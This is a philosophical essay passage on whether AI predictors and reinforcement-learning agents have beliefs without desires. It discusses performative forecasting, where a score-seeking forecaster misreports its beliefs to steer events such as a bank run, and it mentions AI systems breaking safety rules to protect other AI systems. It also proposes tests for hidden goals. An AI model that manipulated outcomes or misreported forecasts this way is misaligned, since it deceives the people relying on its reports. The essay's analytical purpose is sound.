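To get minds with beliefs but no desires, we have to remove the standards as well. We can call these creatures Recorders. A Recorder sees dark clouds, infers that it will rain, and revises the belief when the clouds pass. It still makes mistakes, such as taking smoke for a cloud. But it has no standards by which some weather is better or worse than other weather, and it doesn't hope for any particular weather.

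A Recorder would also lack some of what directs thinking. Roughley lists several typical effects of wanting something, including trying to find out whether the wanted thing is so and noticing information that bears on it. No desire would lead a Recorder to do either. It could draw endless trivial conclusions from any belief, and without a desire to favor some over others, something else would have to control its attention, such as a fixed routine or questions from outside. A system that only responds to questions could work this way. But if a Recorder began choosing where to look in order to settle a question, we could reasonably suspect that it had a goal of finding out.

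On some theories, it is harder to explain what gives the Recorders' beliefs their content. Papineau defines a belief's truth condition by the success of actions that serve desires, so the Recorders' beliefs would have no truth conditions unless something else supplied them. Evolutionary history might. If the Recorders' ancestors had desires, and evolution selected the cloud-recording mechanism because accurate records helped to satisfy them, the mechanism could still have that function. A Recorder that appeared by chance would have neither desires nor a history to give its states content.

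Someone who accepts Stalnaker's definition might say that a Recorder has beliefs because it would act on them if it acquired desires and a body. Strawson's restriction excludes this, since those additions would turn the Recorder into an agent. But a Recorder already has the information it would act on, whereas the pile of chemicals would have to acquire that information along with the agency. Similarly, a car's navigation system has a map and the car's position before anyone enters a destination, and it uses both to choose a route once someone does. This is a good reason to say that the map represents the roads even before there is a destination. Whether such representation amounts to belief depends on how much of belief's usual role one requires, but a purely representational system does not seem incoherent.

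### Whether wanting requires feeling

On a pleasure-based theory, to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*, so a system that can't feel anything has no desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* gives two reasons Strawson has for supporting a theory of this kind. One is that creatures who could feel but not act would still seem to want what would please them. The other is that a state can be about something only in a conscious being, and pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire.

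If nothing without consciousness can have states that are about anything, as this second reason claims, then an unconscious machine has no beliefs either. On Strawson's view, a mind with beliefs but no desires would therefore have to be conscious but incapable of pleasure or displeasure. Someone who thinks an unfeeling machine has beliefs but no desires must accept the pleasure theory of desire without Strawson's general claim about consciousness.

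Roughley argues against the pleasure theory using ordinary cases of wanting something as a means. Jock goes jogging before breakfast and takes cold showers because he wants to be healthy. He wants to do both, but needn't expect to enjoy either. Being disposed to enjoy something isn't enough for wanting it either, since a person may have no desire for a food she has never heard of, even if she is disposed to enjoy it.

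A defender could reply that Jock's desire for health still depends on pleasure, and that his other wants derive from it. *AI Wellbeing* offers a different kind of case, in which an agent acts from duty without any pleasure. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a non-sentient system could in principle have a capacity for a conception of the good. They are discussing John Rawls's political account of personhood, and they do not believe current AI systems have all the capacities it requires.

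Part of the disagreement is about which kind of desire matters. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, but who need not find anything appealing about their being on. Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction affects how well someone's life goes. Even if he is right, the man's disposition still explains why the radios are on. Similarly, an unfeeling system that reliably pursued a target would have a desire-like state, so it wouldn't be purely representational, even if we reserved the word "desire" for states that involve feeling.

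### Whether some beliefs are already desires

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. If that is right, a system could have desires simply because of what it believes about its own reasons. A machine that believes it has a reason to warn a nurse about an infection already wants to warn her. Believing that nurses have reason to wash their hands would not give it a desire, because that belief is about the nurses' reasons. On this view, a mind could have beliefs and no desires as long as it had no beliefs about what it had reason to do. If a system wrote "I have a reason to warn you", that would not establish that it wanted to, because it might not believe what it wrote.

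The obvious objection is that people often believe they have a reason to do something but don't do it. Gregory answers by distinguishing desire from motivation. If Sally knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but carries on, he says, she does want to stop, but her desire doesn't motivate her enough. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

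This works well for Sally, who would probably say that she'd prefer to stop. It is less convincing for a system whose beliefs about its reasons could never affect what it did. Gregory would have to deny that the system had such beliefs, or explain in what sense they could still motivate it. Someone who thinks those beliefs could be inert has a reason to reject his theory.

Animals raise the opposite problem, since a cat seems to want milk without having beliefs about reasons. Gregory suggests that cats might have a minimal grasp of reasons, or might have only "drives", which motivate without depending on such beliefs. An AI system that pursued a target without beliefs about reasons could also have drives. It would have no desires in Gregory's sense, but its drives would still have world-to-mind fit.

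David Lewis developed a more technical objection to a related view, on which the strength of a rational person's desire for *p* equals her degree of belief that *p* would be good. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a plan will go ahead and a 0.5 probability that it would be good, and treats these two questions as independent. Each of the four possible combinations then has a probability of 0.25, and on this view her desire for the plan has a strength of 0.5.

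Now she learns only that she can rule out one possibility, that the plan will not go ahead and would not be good. The other three then have a probability of one third each. Since the plan would be good in two of them, her degree of belief that it would be good rises to about 0.67. But in the decision theory Lewis uses, the strength of her desire depends only on the possibilities in which the plan goes ahead. Their relative probabilities haven't changed, so her desire stays at 0.5, when it was supposed to equal her degree of belief.

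Defenders have replied by changing how they state the connection between desire and goodness, or by denying that decision theory captures the relevant kind of desire. Gregory leaves Lewis's argument aside. He claims that having some desire is believing one has some reason, and it isn't obvious that an argument about matching strengths applies to this claim.

An evaluator who reports that a system has beliefs and no desires is therefore relying on particular theories of both.

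| Theory | Could there be a purely representational mind? |
|---|---|
| Stalnaker's definitions | No. Without desires, nothing distinguishes one belief from another. |
| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) | Probably not. The interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together. |
| Lewis's platitudes | No, unless the theory accepts an incomplete fit. |
| Humberstone's account | No. Every believer has at least one intention. |
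| Functionalism based on evidence and inference | Yes. |
| Representationalism | Yes, if a representation need only be ready for use in getting what one wants. |
| Schwitzgebel's mixture of dispositions | At most as a borderline case. |
| Pleasure-based theory of desire | Yes, but lacking pleasure is not enough. The mind must also have no unfelt goals. |
| Gregory's view of desire | Yes, if it has no beliefs about its own reasons and no drives. |

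## Applying the criteria to a trained predictor

Among existing AI systems, a base model is the likeliest to be purely representational, because its developers train it only to predict text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction for general readers, compares the task to finishing someone else's writing, such as a moisturiser review that breaks off after "the difference is night and". Almost anyone would write "day". During training, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

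loss = −ln (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose the text reads "She opened the fridge and took out the milk", and the model is given the words before "milk". If it gives "milk" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After many such steps, on this text and others, the model might give "milk" a probability of 0.6, which lowers the loss to about 0.51. Training never changes the text to match the model's prediction, for example by replacing "milk" with "butter".

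A model can have a loss above zero without making a mistake. If "milk" follows in 60 percent of similar texts, a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of about 0.67, treating all other words as one alternative. A model that gives it 0.9 does better when the word is "milk" but much worse when it isn't, and averages 0.98. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that this loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, a rule for grading forecasters. Under that rule, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they really hold, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

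### What the three criteria imply

By the standard used in training, a mismatch between prediction and text is an error in the prediction, so the prediction is belief-like under the mistake criterion. But the prediction represents the text, not the things the text describes. A model that gives "flat" a high probability after "The Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is" has made no mistake by this standard. Whether the model also has belief-like states about the Earth is a separate question that requires evidence from inside the network.

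The case is less clear when the model generates text. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. There is no existing next word for the prediction to match, and a high probability for "milk" makes "milk" likely to be the next word. In that respect the prediction resembles an order. But if the program picks "butter", nobody has failed to carry out the prediction, which gave "butter" some probability too. So the mistake criterion still gives no reason to ascribe a desire.

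To apply the persistence criterion, a tester could insert the sentence "There was nothing in the fridge but butter". The probability of "milk" will drop sharply, as it should if the underlying state is belief-like. Other states are harder to change. The weights stay fixed after training, so a model may keep predicting a city's old name after the city has changed it. That state persists, but the model does nothing to change the city's name back, so the persistence criterion doesn't settle whether the state is belief-like or desire-like.

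To test for a desire, the tester has to let the model write. Suppose a story is heading for a wedding, and the tester adds a paragraph in which the bride emigrates. If the model brings her back to get married, that is weak evidence of a desire, because human authors often do the same. It would be much stronger evidence if weddings also kept appearing in the model's recipes and tax advice, far more often than in comparable human writing.

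Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night", and a state inside the model represents that the next line will end in "light". This state makes words leading up to "light" more probable. Training kept it because poets write lines that lead up to their rhymes. Training can't have kept it for producing the rhyme, since the poem was finished before the model was trained on it, so the state is descriptive by the function criterion. Yet when the model writes its own couplet, the same state guides the line towards "light" as a plan would. If a tester inserts an awkward word and the model still gets the line to end in "light", the state could count as desire-like by the persistence criterion.

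The function and persistence criteria can therefore classify the same state differently, even when everyone agrees on how it works. An evaluator who wants to know what the system will do when it generates text should give more weight to persistence, because a state's history in training doesn't limit its effects in later use.

### The loss, the model's goals and the characters' goals

Saying that a language model "wants to predict the next token" can confuse three different things. Suppose a base model is continuing a thriller in which a woman called Mara plans to burn down a bridge.

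The loss explains why the weights have the values they have, just as survival explains why animals have hearts. But a heart doesn't aim at survival, and after training, the model can generate text without anyone calculating a loss.

A *goal of the model's own* would be a desire-like state inside the trained network, whether for a low loss or for something else. A model that wanted a low loss and could write text would have a reason to write something very easy to predict, such as one word over and over. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, but that is poor evidence of such a goal, because after a word has appeared twenty times in a row, the same word again is a good prediction. A model that steered varied text toward monotonous text by several different routes would be better evidence.

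To predict what Mara does next, the model has to represent her goal. That representation is belief-like. Its content is that Mara wants the bridge to burn, and it is wrong if she turns out to be an undercover police officer protecting the bridge. Chalmers proposes that researchers work toward "thought logging", which means recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A log for this model would have to distinguish the goal that the bridge burn from the belief that Mara has this goal, although both involve the same concepts. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network encodes in its activations, from standing ones, which it encodes in its weights. The model need only represent Mara's plan in its activations while it works on the thriller. A standing goal of the model's own should also affect text that has nothing to do with Mara.

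A character's goal can have real effects even if the model has no goals of its own. If a program connects the model's text to the controls of a real drawbridge, Mara's plan could damage the bridge. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may pick up human drives by learning to continue human writing. This could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which did nothing for the user's goal. Most systems that act this way have had further training, so their behaviour is weak evidence about base models. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with no goals of its own will produce harmless output.

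### Simulation and role-play

One popular account describes a base model as a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics, which govern both a person walking to a shop and a rock rolling downhill but have no destination of their own. Likewise, a model can continue a text about an ambitious politician or a text about the weather. *Heads or Tails* (2025) gives the account more exact terms, which it defines through causal models. The simulator produces a *simulacrum*, a likeness of some *referent*, and an *observer* may assess how good the likeness is. Simulation requires that the likeness behave consistently with the causes and effects in the observer's model of the referent.

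*Heads or Tails* also treats simulation as relative to the observer for practical purposes, and notes that researchers disagree about whether language models simulate certain systems at all. Two observers might therefore disagree about whether the model is simulating an arsonist or only producing sentences about one, but they could still agree on whether the text keeps returning to the bridge after someone edits it. The second question is more useful for a test of goals.

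Role-play is a closely related comparison. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), two friends, Roberta and Callum, play the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Cadenza follows the queen everywhere and answers every question with a long philosophical treatise. Predicting what he will do requires referring to his beliefs and desires, so by interpretationist standards he is at least a plausible candidate for having a mind. The paper also gives interpretationist grounds for resisting this conclusion.

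Unlike a human player, a base model needs no desires to play a character. Callum plays Cadenza because he has desires of his own, such as to enjoy the game, whereas the model produces Mara's next line because training gave it weights that continue thrillers in this way. Saying that the model "plays" Mara therefore doesn't imply that there is a player with its own purposes.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the main successor to these accounts. It proposes that models learn to simulate diverse characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The version posted on a forum denies that the simulation engine uses the Assistant as a puppet "for its own ends". Marks, Lindsey and Olah have found the account useful but are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic's summary of the work leaves open whether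 the later training adds goals beyond producing plausible text. That doubt concerns chat assistants, so it doesn't count against the verdict on base models.

A comment on *The persona selection model* instead describes a flexible mechanism for simulating *authors*, which adds another set of goals to distinguish from the model's. The thriller's author may want Mara to fail at the last moment because that makes a better ending. If the model writes that Mara's plan fails, it may be following the author's goal and still have none of its own.

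### When a forecast affects what it forecasts

A base model learns from finished text, which its predictions can't change. A published forecast may be different. Suppose a newspaper uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a 90 percent chance, worried depositors make the chance 90 percent. If it announces 5 percent, they stay calm and the chance is 5 percent. Either forecast would be accurate, but they have different expected losses:

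- 90 percent: 0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33
- 5 percent: 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.95 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 0.20

A system that chose forecasts by their expected loss would announce 5 percent. That forecast is good for the bank, but the system would choose it only because it makes the outcome closer to certain. If the alternatives were 90 and 98 percent, with expected losses of 0.33 and 0.10, the same system would announce 98 percent and make a run almost inevitable.

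The example simplifies one from Oesterheld and colleagues, who call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after its announcement has had its effect. In their version, announcing a probability *p* makes the real probability

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 percent, but with the logarithmic loss, the announcement with the lowest expected loss is about 97 percent, which makes a run about 94 percent likely. Its expected loss is about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an honest 10 or 90 percent, because the exaggeration pushes the outcome closer to certainty, and this lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. So a system that cared only about its score would have reason both to influence events and to misreport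 its beliefs.

Whether training produces such a system depends on how it uses the outcomes:

| Training | Effect on the bank forecast |
|---|---|
| The model learns from finished text. | No forecast affected the outcomes in the text, so training doesn't reward influence. |
| The model forecasts, and each update treats the resulting outcome as fixed. | The forecast moves towards a fixed point, and the starting forecast determines which one. |
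| Developers try many versions and keep those with the lowest loss after publication. | Versions that make outcomes easier to predict have an advantage. |

The newspaper example illustrates the second row. An initial forecast of 50 percent makes a run 47.6 percent likely, so training lowers the forecast slightly. Readers respond to the new forecast, and the process continues down to 10 percent. A forecast that starts at 70 percent rises to 90. The procedure never compares 10 with 90 to choose the one with the lower loss. In the third row, the developers make this kind of comparison when they choose between versions, even if nobody intends it. Versions that announce 5 percent have an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for versions that announce 90 percent, so the developers keep the former.

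*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) discusses the same problem in content recommendation. A recommender can improve its performance by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are so that they are easier to predict. Changing the training method can reveal a previously hidden incentive for the second strategy.

Even ordinary text prediction can involve a slow loop of this kind. In an example from *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If the next model performs the same computation, training reinforces that computation, partly because the earlier model's output changed the training text. According to the post, this does not mean the model wants anything. That seems right for a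 single explanation, but the example weakens the argument that prediction training can only select for matching the world.

### Whether favouring the easier forecast is a desire

Two forecasters might both announce a 5 percent chance of a bank run. The first calculates the expected loss of every possible announcement and publishes the one with the lowest. Its target is low expected loss. When a draft forecast does badly, the target persists and makes the forecaster look for a better one. If a fault makes it publish 90 percent, the mistake is in what it did, not in its target. The target is therefore a desire-like state by the mistake and persistence criteria. It is a target of low loss, and a calm bank is only a means of achieving that.

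The second forecaster was selected over other versions and simply has a habit of announcing low risk estimates for banks. Under the function criterion, this habit can still have a directive function, because selection favoured it partly for calming depositors. But the forecaster need not represent calming depositors as a goal. On Ward's account, its habit would be a trigger, not a directive representation.

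A tester could tell the two apart by changing how the depositors react. For example, if depositors had learned to distrust reassuring forecasts, announcing 5 percent would cause a panic. If the tester made this clear to both systems, the first would look for a different announcement and the second would keep announcing 5 percent.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a powerful predictor designed to have no goals. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system would learn to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. It would help scientists, assist in research on safer AI, and check the actions that other AI systems propose.

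The 2025 proposal deals with self-fulfilling forecasts by having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or its answer has no effect. The system could then give the probability of a bank run without choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts of 5 and 90 percent. This removes the opportunity to steer the outcome, but the answer may be wrong about the real world once the newspaper prints it.

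*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design, which begins by rewriting the training data. Most sentences become records that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs count as facts. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record of what the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025. The system then has to estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. "Torture is wrong" would likewise become a record that a certain person said so. The paper leaves open whether moral claims can be true, and does not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth if there is such a thing.

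The design has four main parts:

- The *Predictor* takes a question and a context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from an initial set of probabilities and the data.
- The *Explainer* suggests unobserved facts that might bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are.
- The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release.
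- The *Guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make some specified harm more likely, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The increase is measured in log-odds. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a Guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because nothing in its training is allowed to reward it for the consequences of its answers. Developers must not choose between saved versions by how accurate they were in use, which rules out the third row of the table above. The Predictor can still learn what its answers would cause. It can estimate the chance of a bank run if the newspaper announces a 5 percent chance, and if it announces a 90 percent chance. If both figures are fixed points,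 meaning that each would be accurate if announced, the Scaffold chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

This moves the choice from the Predictor to the Scaffold, which is still part of the system. A Scaffold that outputs 5 percent to prevent harm has a desire-like state in the generalized sense, much as a thermostat does. The paper accepts that the complete system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. An evaluator therefore has to specify whether a verdict is about the Predictor or the complete system.

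### Whether the Predictor would stay without goals

The argument that it would stay without goals starts from the idea that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. A Predictor that wanted to help a dangerous plan would have to underestimate the risk again and again. Bengio and colleagues show that, under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

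*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that *R* is small because coordinated errors are rare, and that *C* is small because training gets no signal about consequences. It acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice.

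The paper illustrates the scale with a hypothetical Guardrail for a mental health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper warns that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The warning is important because a goal would make the errors correlated. One internal state that lowered every risk estimate for this chatbot could produce all 10,000, and the calculation doesn't show how rare that state is.

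Bengio and colleagues also define a formal test of disinterest, which says that training should treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of equally likely futures. Their example is a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. Any probability of "up" between 25 and 75 percent becomes accurate once announced, so a Predictor could push the number towards 5 by announcing 75 percent below 5 and 25 percent above it. A Predictor with the required symmetry that announces 75 percent at 3 must announce 25 percent at −3. The Predictor that steers towards 5 fails the test because it announces 75 percent at both.

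However, a Predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies the symmetry condition. It announces 25 percent at 3 and 75 percent at −3, as the symmetry requires, and it holds the number near 0 like a thermostat. A system can therefore satisfy a formal condition of neutrality and still have something like a set point. The paper points out this gap and shows that a random starting position closes it in a version where the numbers run in a circle.

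Another objection is that training for accuracy might produce a hidden process with aims of its own. The design requires the system to state its reasons in sentences, which people can read and the Predictor can check. But the paper concedes that a network could contain knowledge that never reaches those sentences. It replies that a hidden process would still have to make coordinated errors to do harm, so this objection again depends on the size of *R* and *C*.

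Another worry is that even pure inquiry needs aims. A scientist has to choose which experiment to run, and a reasoner with limited time has to choose which possibilities to consider. According to the 2025 proposal, probabilities can be enough to design experiments. A system can calculate that one experiment would provide more information than another about which of two theories is true, without wanting to know the answer. A human can then decide whether to run the experiment.

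The reply is less convincing when the system makes the choice itself. The Explainer learns to choose which unobserved facts to consider, based on whether they help explain the data. It plausibly has states whose function is to bring about better predictions, which would make them directive. Bengio and colleagues allow the system to use tools such as databases if this reduces error on the current question, and they require any learned part that selects tools to be judged by whether predictions improve, not by its effects on the world. The system still has an aim, though a narrow one, so it seems fairer to say that the design tries to confine desire-like states to inquiry and to visible code than that it eliminates them.

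The design also doesn't prevent others from adding goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that someone could in principle recover ordinary next-token probabilities from the Predictor. That person could then sample from these in a loop to make the Predictor write Mara's next move. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks and operational controls. The design is so far a set of requirements, and the 2026 paper does not include a finished algorithm for rewriting the data.

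### Evidence that a predictor has acquired a desire

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system shows a behavioural sign of intention when it reliably reaches an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never reach. A base model that reliably completes sonnets shows this sign, but so would any accurate predictor of sonnets. The sign is therefore informative only if the system reaches the outcome more reliably than accurate prediction would explain. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly recommends asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. By that standard, we should attribute a goal to the predictor itself only if the goal explains something that its predictions and its characters' goals don't.

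Several findings would meet that standard:

- **It misreports in order to influence.** A tester asks the system how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper announced 97 percent, and it answers 94. If it still recommends announcing 97 as its honest forecast, it isn't just reporting what it expects.
- **It prefers one kind of fixed point.** Developers retrain the system from many different starting points, and it always settles on the forecast that makes the outcome most certain. They would also need to check that the training data didn't favour such forecasts for some other reason.
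- **It finds another route.** The tester blocks the usual way of reaching an outcome, and the system reaches it differently, whichever character or kind of text it is working on.
- **Its bias depends on having influence.** The tester compares forecasts for publication with forecasts that will stay sealed until after the event.

The sealed forecasts are especially useful for telling a desire from a mistaken belief. Even an honest system may give different sealed and published forecasts, because publication changes what depositors do, so the tester should measure each forecast's error against what happens in its own condition. If the system wrongly believes that banks are very safe, it will underestimate the chance of a run in both conditions. If it has a desire-like state about keeping banks calm, the error should appear mainly in the published forecasts. Finding an internal state that controls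 only this second error would considerably strengthen the case for a desire.

Failing to find any of this is weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that finding many dangerous Predictors would refute their claim that such Predictors are rare, but that a search could not by itself confirm it. Knowing that a model learned only from finished text is stronger evidence, because such training doesn't directly reward influence, but a steering state could still have arisen as a by-product. The persistence criterion would count that state as a desire if it resisted contrary evidence and guided what the model wrote. The function criterion would not, since training never selected the state for steering, though its effects on the model's output would be the same either way.

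## Applying the criteria to a system trained by reward

Unlike a base model, which learns from finished text, a system trained by reinforcement learning tries actions, and each action affects both its reward and the situation it faces next. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares this to a newcomer finding her way around London with a map and some trial and error.

Take a hospital robot that delivers trays. At a junction it can use the lift or the ramp, and for each it stores an *estimated value*, which is roughly the total reward it can expect from that choice onwards. After each try, a common rule updates the estimate:

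target = reward + discount × best next value

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (target − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for the lift is 2. The robot takes the lift and gets a reward of 5 for delivering a tray on the floor above. From there, the best of its next actions has an estimated value of 3. The *discount* makes later rewards count for less, and here it is 0.9, so the target is 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. The *learning rate* sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. If it is 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (7.7 − 2) = 2.57. The estimate climbs towards 7.7 if every later trip goes the same way, and falls if the lift breaks down and the rewards stop.

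When the robot isn't experimenting, it takes the action with the highest estimate. If the ramp's estimate is 2.4, the robot would have chosen the ramp before this update and will now choose the lift.

### What the estimate represents

The robot revises its estimate in response to what happens, as it should revise a belief. But the estimate also determines what the robot does, which makes it more like a desire. It is easier to classify the estimate once we specify which proposition we are asking about.

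One candidate proposition is that taking the lift leads to about 2.57 in reward. The estimate is plainly belief-like towards this proposition. If the lift leads to 7.7, the estimate is wrong, and further trips will correct it. The robot does not try to keep its reward at 2.57. If that number were a set point, like 21 degrees on a thermostat, the robot would try to get less reward whenever it was getting more than 2.57.

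Another candidate is that the tray is upstairs. When the robot sees that the tray is still downstairs, its estimate for carrying the tray up doesn't fall, and it sets off with the tray. By the persistence criterion, the estimate behaves like a desire. It would fall if delivered trays stopped earning reward, but ordinary desires often change in a similar way, as when the thirsty woman stops wanting water that she learns is contaminated.

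There is a good argument that the estimate is only part of a desire-like state. If an engineer changed one line of the software so that the robot took the action with the *lowest* estimate, the estimates would be as accurate as before, but the robot would avoid everything it used to pursue. It seems that the estimates describe what actions lead to, and the rule for choosing between them directs the robot's behavior. A program that calculated such estimates for a chess commentator, but never chose a move, could be purely representational.

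The function criterion gives a less clear result. The robot has its estimates because they helped it choose well, which they could do only if they were roughly accurate. If the robot uses them only for choosing, they resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. If the hospital's planners also use them to decide whether the lift is worth repairing, the estimates look more like beliefs.

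### Three designs

Reinforcement learning is a training method, and the systems it trains choose actions in different ways. Three simplified designs for the hospital robot show how much these differences matter.

The first robot stores a map and a goal, "the tray is in the laboratory", and searches the map for a route that achieves the goal. The second stores no such goal, only learned values for its actions. The third has only a *policy*, a rule that takes a situation to an action. The policy is a neural network that receives the camera image and outputs a motor command. Training made commands that led to reward more likely, but the developers gave the network no separate goal or table of values.

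| Criterion | Goal with search | Learned values | Bare policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The goal is desire-like and the map belief-like. A tray in the wrong place is an error in the delivery. | An estimate is belief-like about future reward. | No separate state sets a standard, so any standard must come from training, the developers or the users. |
| Persistence | The goal survives the news that the tray is elsewhere and prompts a delivery. | The estimate survives that news, but not the news that deliveries earn nothing. | There is no obvious state to test, though the behaviour may persist. |
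| Function | The goal is directive, because engineers put it there to guide the search. | The estimate both describes and directs. | Training kept the policy for the reward it brought, but its parts may be only triggers. |

All three criteria give the same result for the first design because, like a thermostat, it keeps its goal separate from its representation of the world. An engineer can replace "laboratory" with "pharmacy" without changing the map. The second robot has no comparable entry to edit. To send it to the pharmacy, she would have to change the rewards and retrain it, or alter many estimates by hand.

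"Bare" describes what the developers built into the third robot, and training may have added more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite growing evidence that networks with no built-in model of their surroundings learn one anyway, and may even plan. So it would be too early to conclude that the third robot has no goal just because its designers didn't build in a component for one. If the designers blocked the lift and the ramp, and the robot found its way through the basement for the first time, it would be reasonable to look for a state representing the destination.

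### Theories of desire that start from reward

Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder's *reward theory* identifies desire with a role in learning rather than with a direction of fit. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that, on this theory, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning signal. Suppose Juan, an inexperienced dancer, matches his partner's step and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wants the smile or something it signifies, such as approval. He can have this desire while asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised. The theory does not count Quinn's man, who turns on every radio he sees, as desiring to do so, because a disposition to act is not enough for desire.

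Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, applies the theory to *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses them to choose actions, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires. The theory does not require pleasure, and Tan cites an experiment on people addicted to heroin as evidence that reward doesn't either. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that subjects in a separate study rated as worthless, but they would not do so for saline.

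The reward theory has an awkward consequence for the hospital robot. Suppose the developers switch off the training software that supplies the robot's rewards before delivering it to the hospital. Delivering a tray then no longer triggers any learning. By the reward theory, the robot would seem to have lost its desire to deliver trays when the software was switched off, though it goes on delivering them exactly as before. A defender could say that the desire belonged to the robot and the training software together. That may be true, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what the robot will do now.

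Pober's revision helps here. A reward system calculates actual and expected reward, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states involved in calculating actual reward, whereas Pober identifies them with states involved in calculating expected reward. In one of Pober's examples, Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought, but she tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Her reward system was presumably set up to treat the taste as a reward before she arrived, so the original theory seems to imply that she already wanted frog legs. On Pober's version, she didn't want them until she came to expect them to be rewarding.

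The two theories also disagree about addiction, but in the opposite direction. The reward systems of people with addictions keep predicting more reward from the drug than it brings. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction, not an intrinsic desire, whereas Pober holds that desires are predictions of this kind. A similar fault could leave the robot's estimate for the lift stuck at 20 long after taking the lift had stopped earning any reward, and the robot would keep taking it. Pober's theory fits this behaviour better. It can also allow for desires in a robot whose learning is switched off, provided that a stored estimate still counts as an expectation.

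In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that desires do not have world-to-mind fit. On this account, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome that includes some degree of pleasure. The pleasure, which need not be conscious, represents adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the organism. A desire can therefore be correct or incorrect, like a belief. Desires are used to calculate which option is best, and the resulting intention has world-to-mind fit. Carruthers adds that desires come with an automatic urge to move, which also has world-to-mind fit but influences the decision only indirectly.

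Leaving pleasure aside, the hospital robot fits this description well. Its estimate for the lift corresponds to the desire, and its selection of the lift to the intention. But if Carruthers is right, finding "desires" in a system doesn't show that it has any state with world-to-mind fit. The program that values chess moves for a commentator would have something like Carruthers's desires and still be purely representational. The robot would not be purely representational, because it selects an action and carries it out.

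### Agency without a verdict on desire

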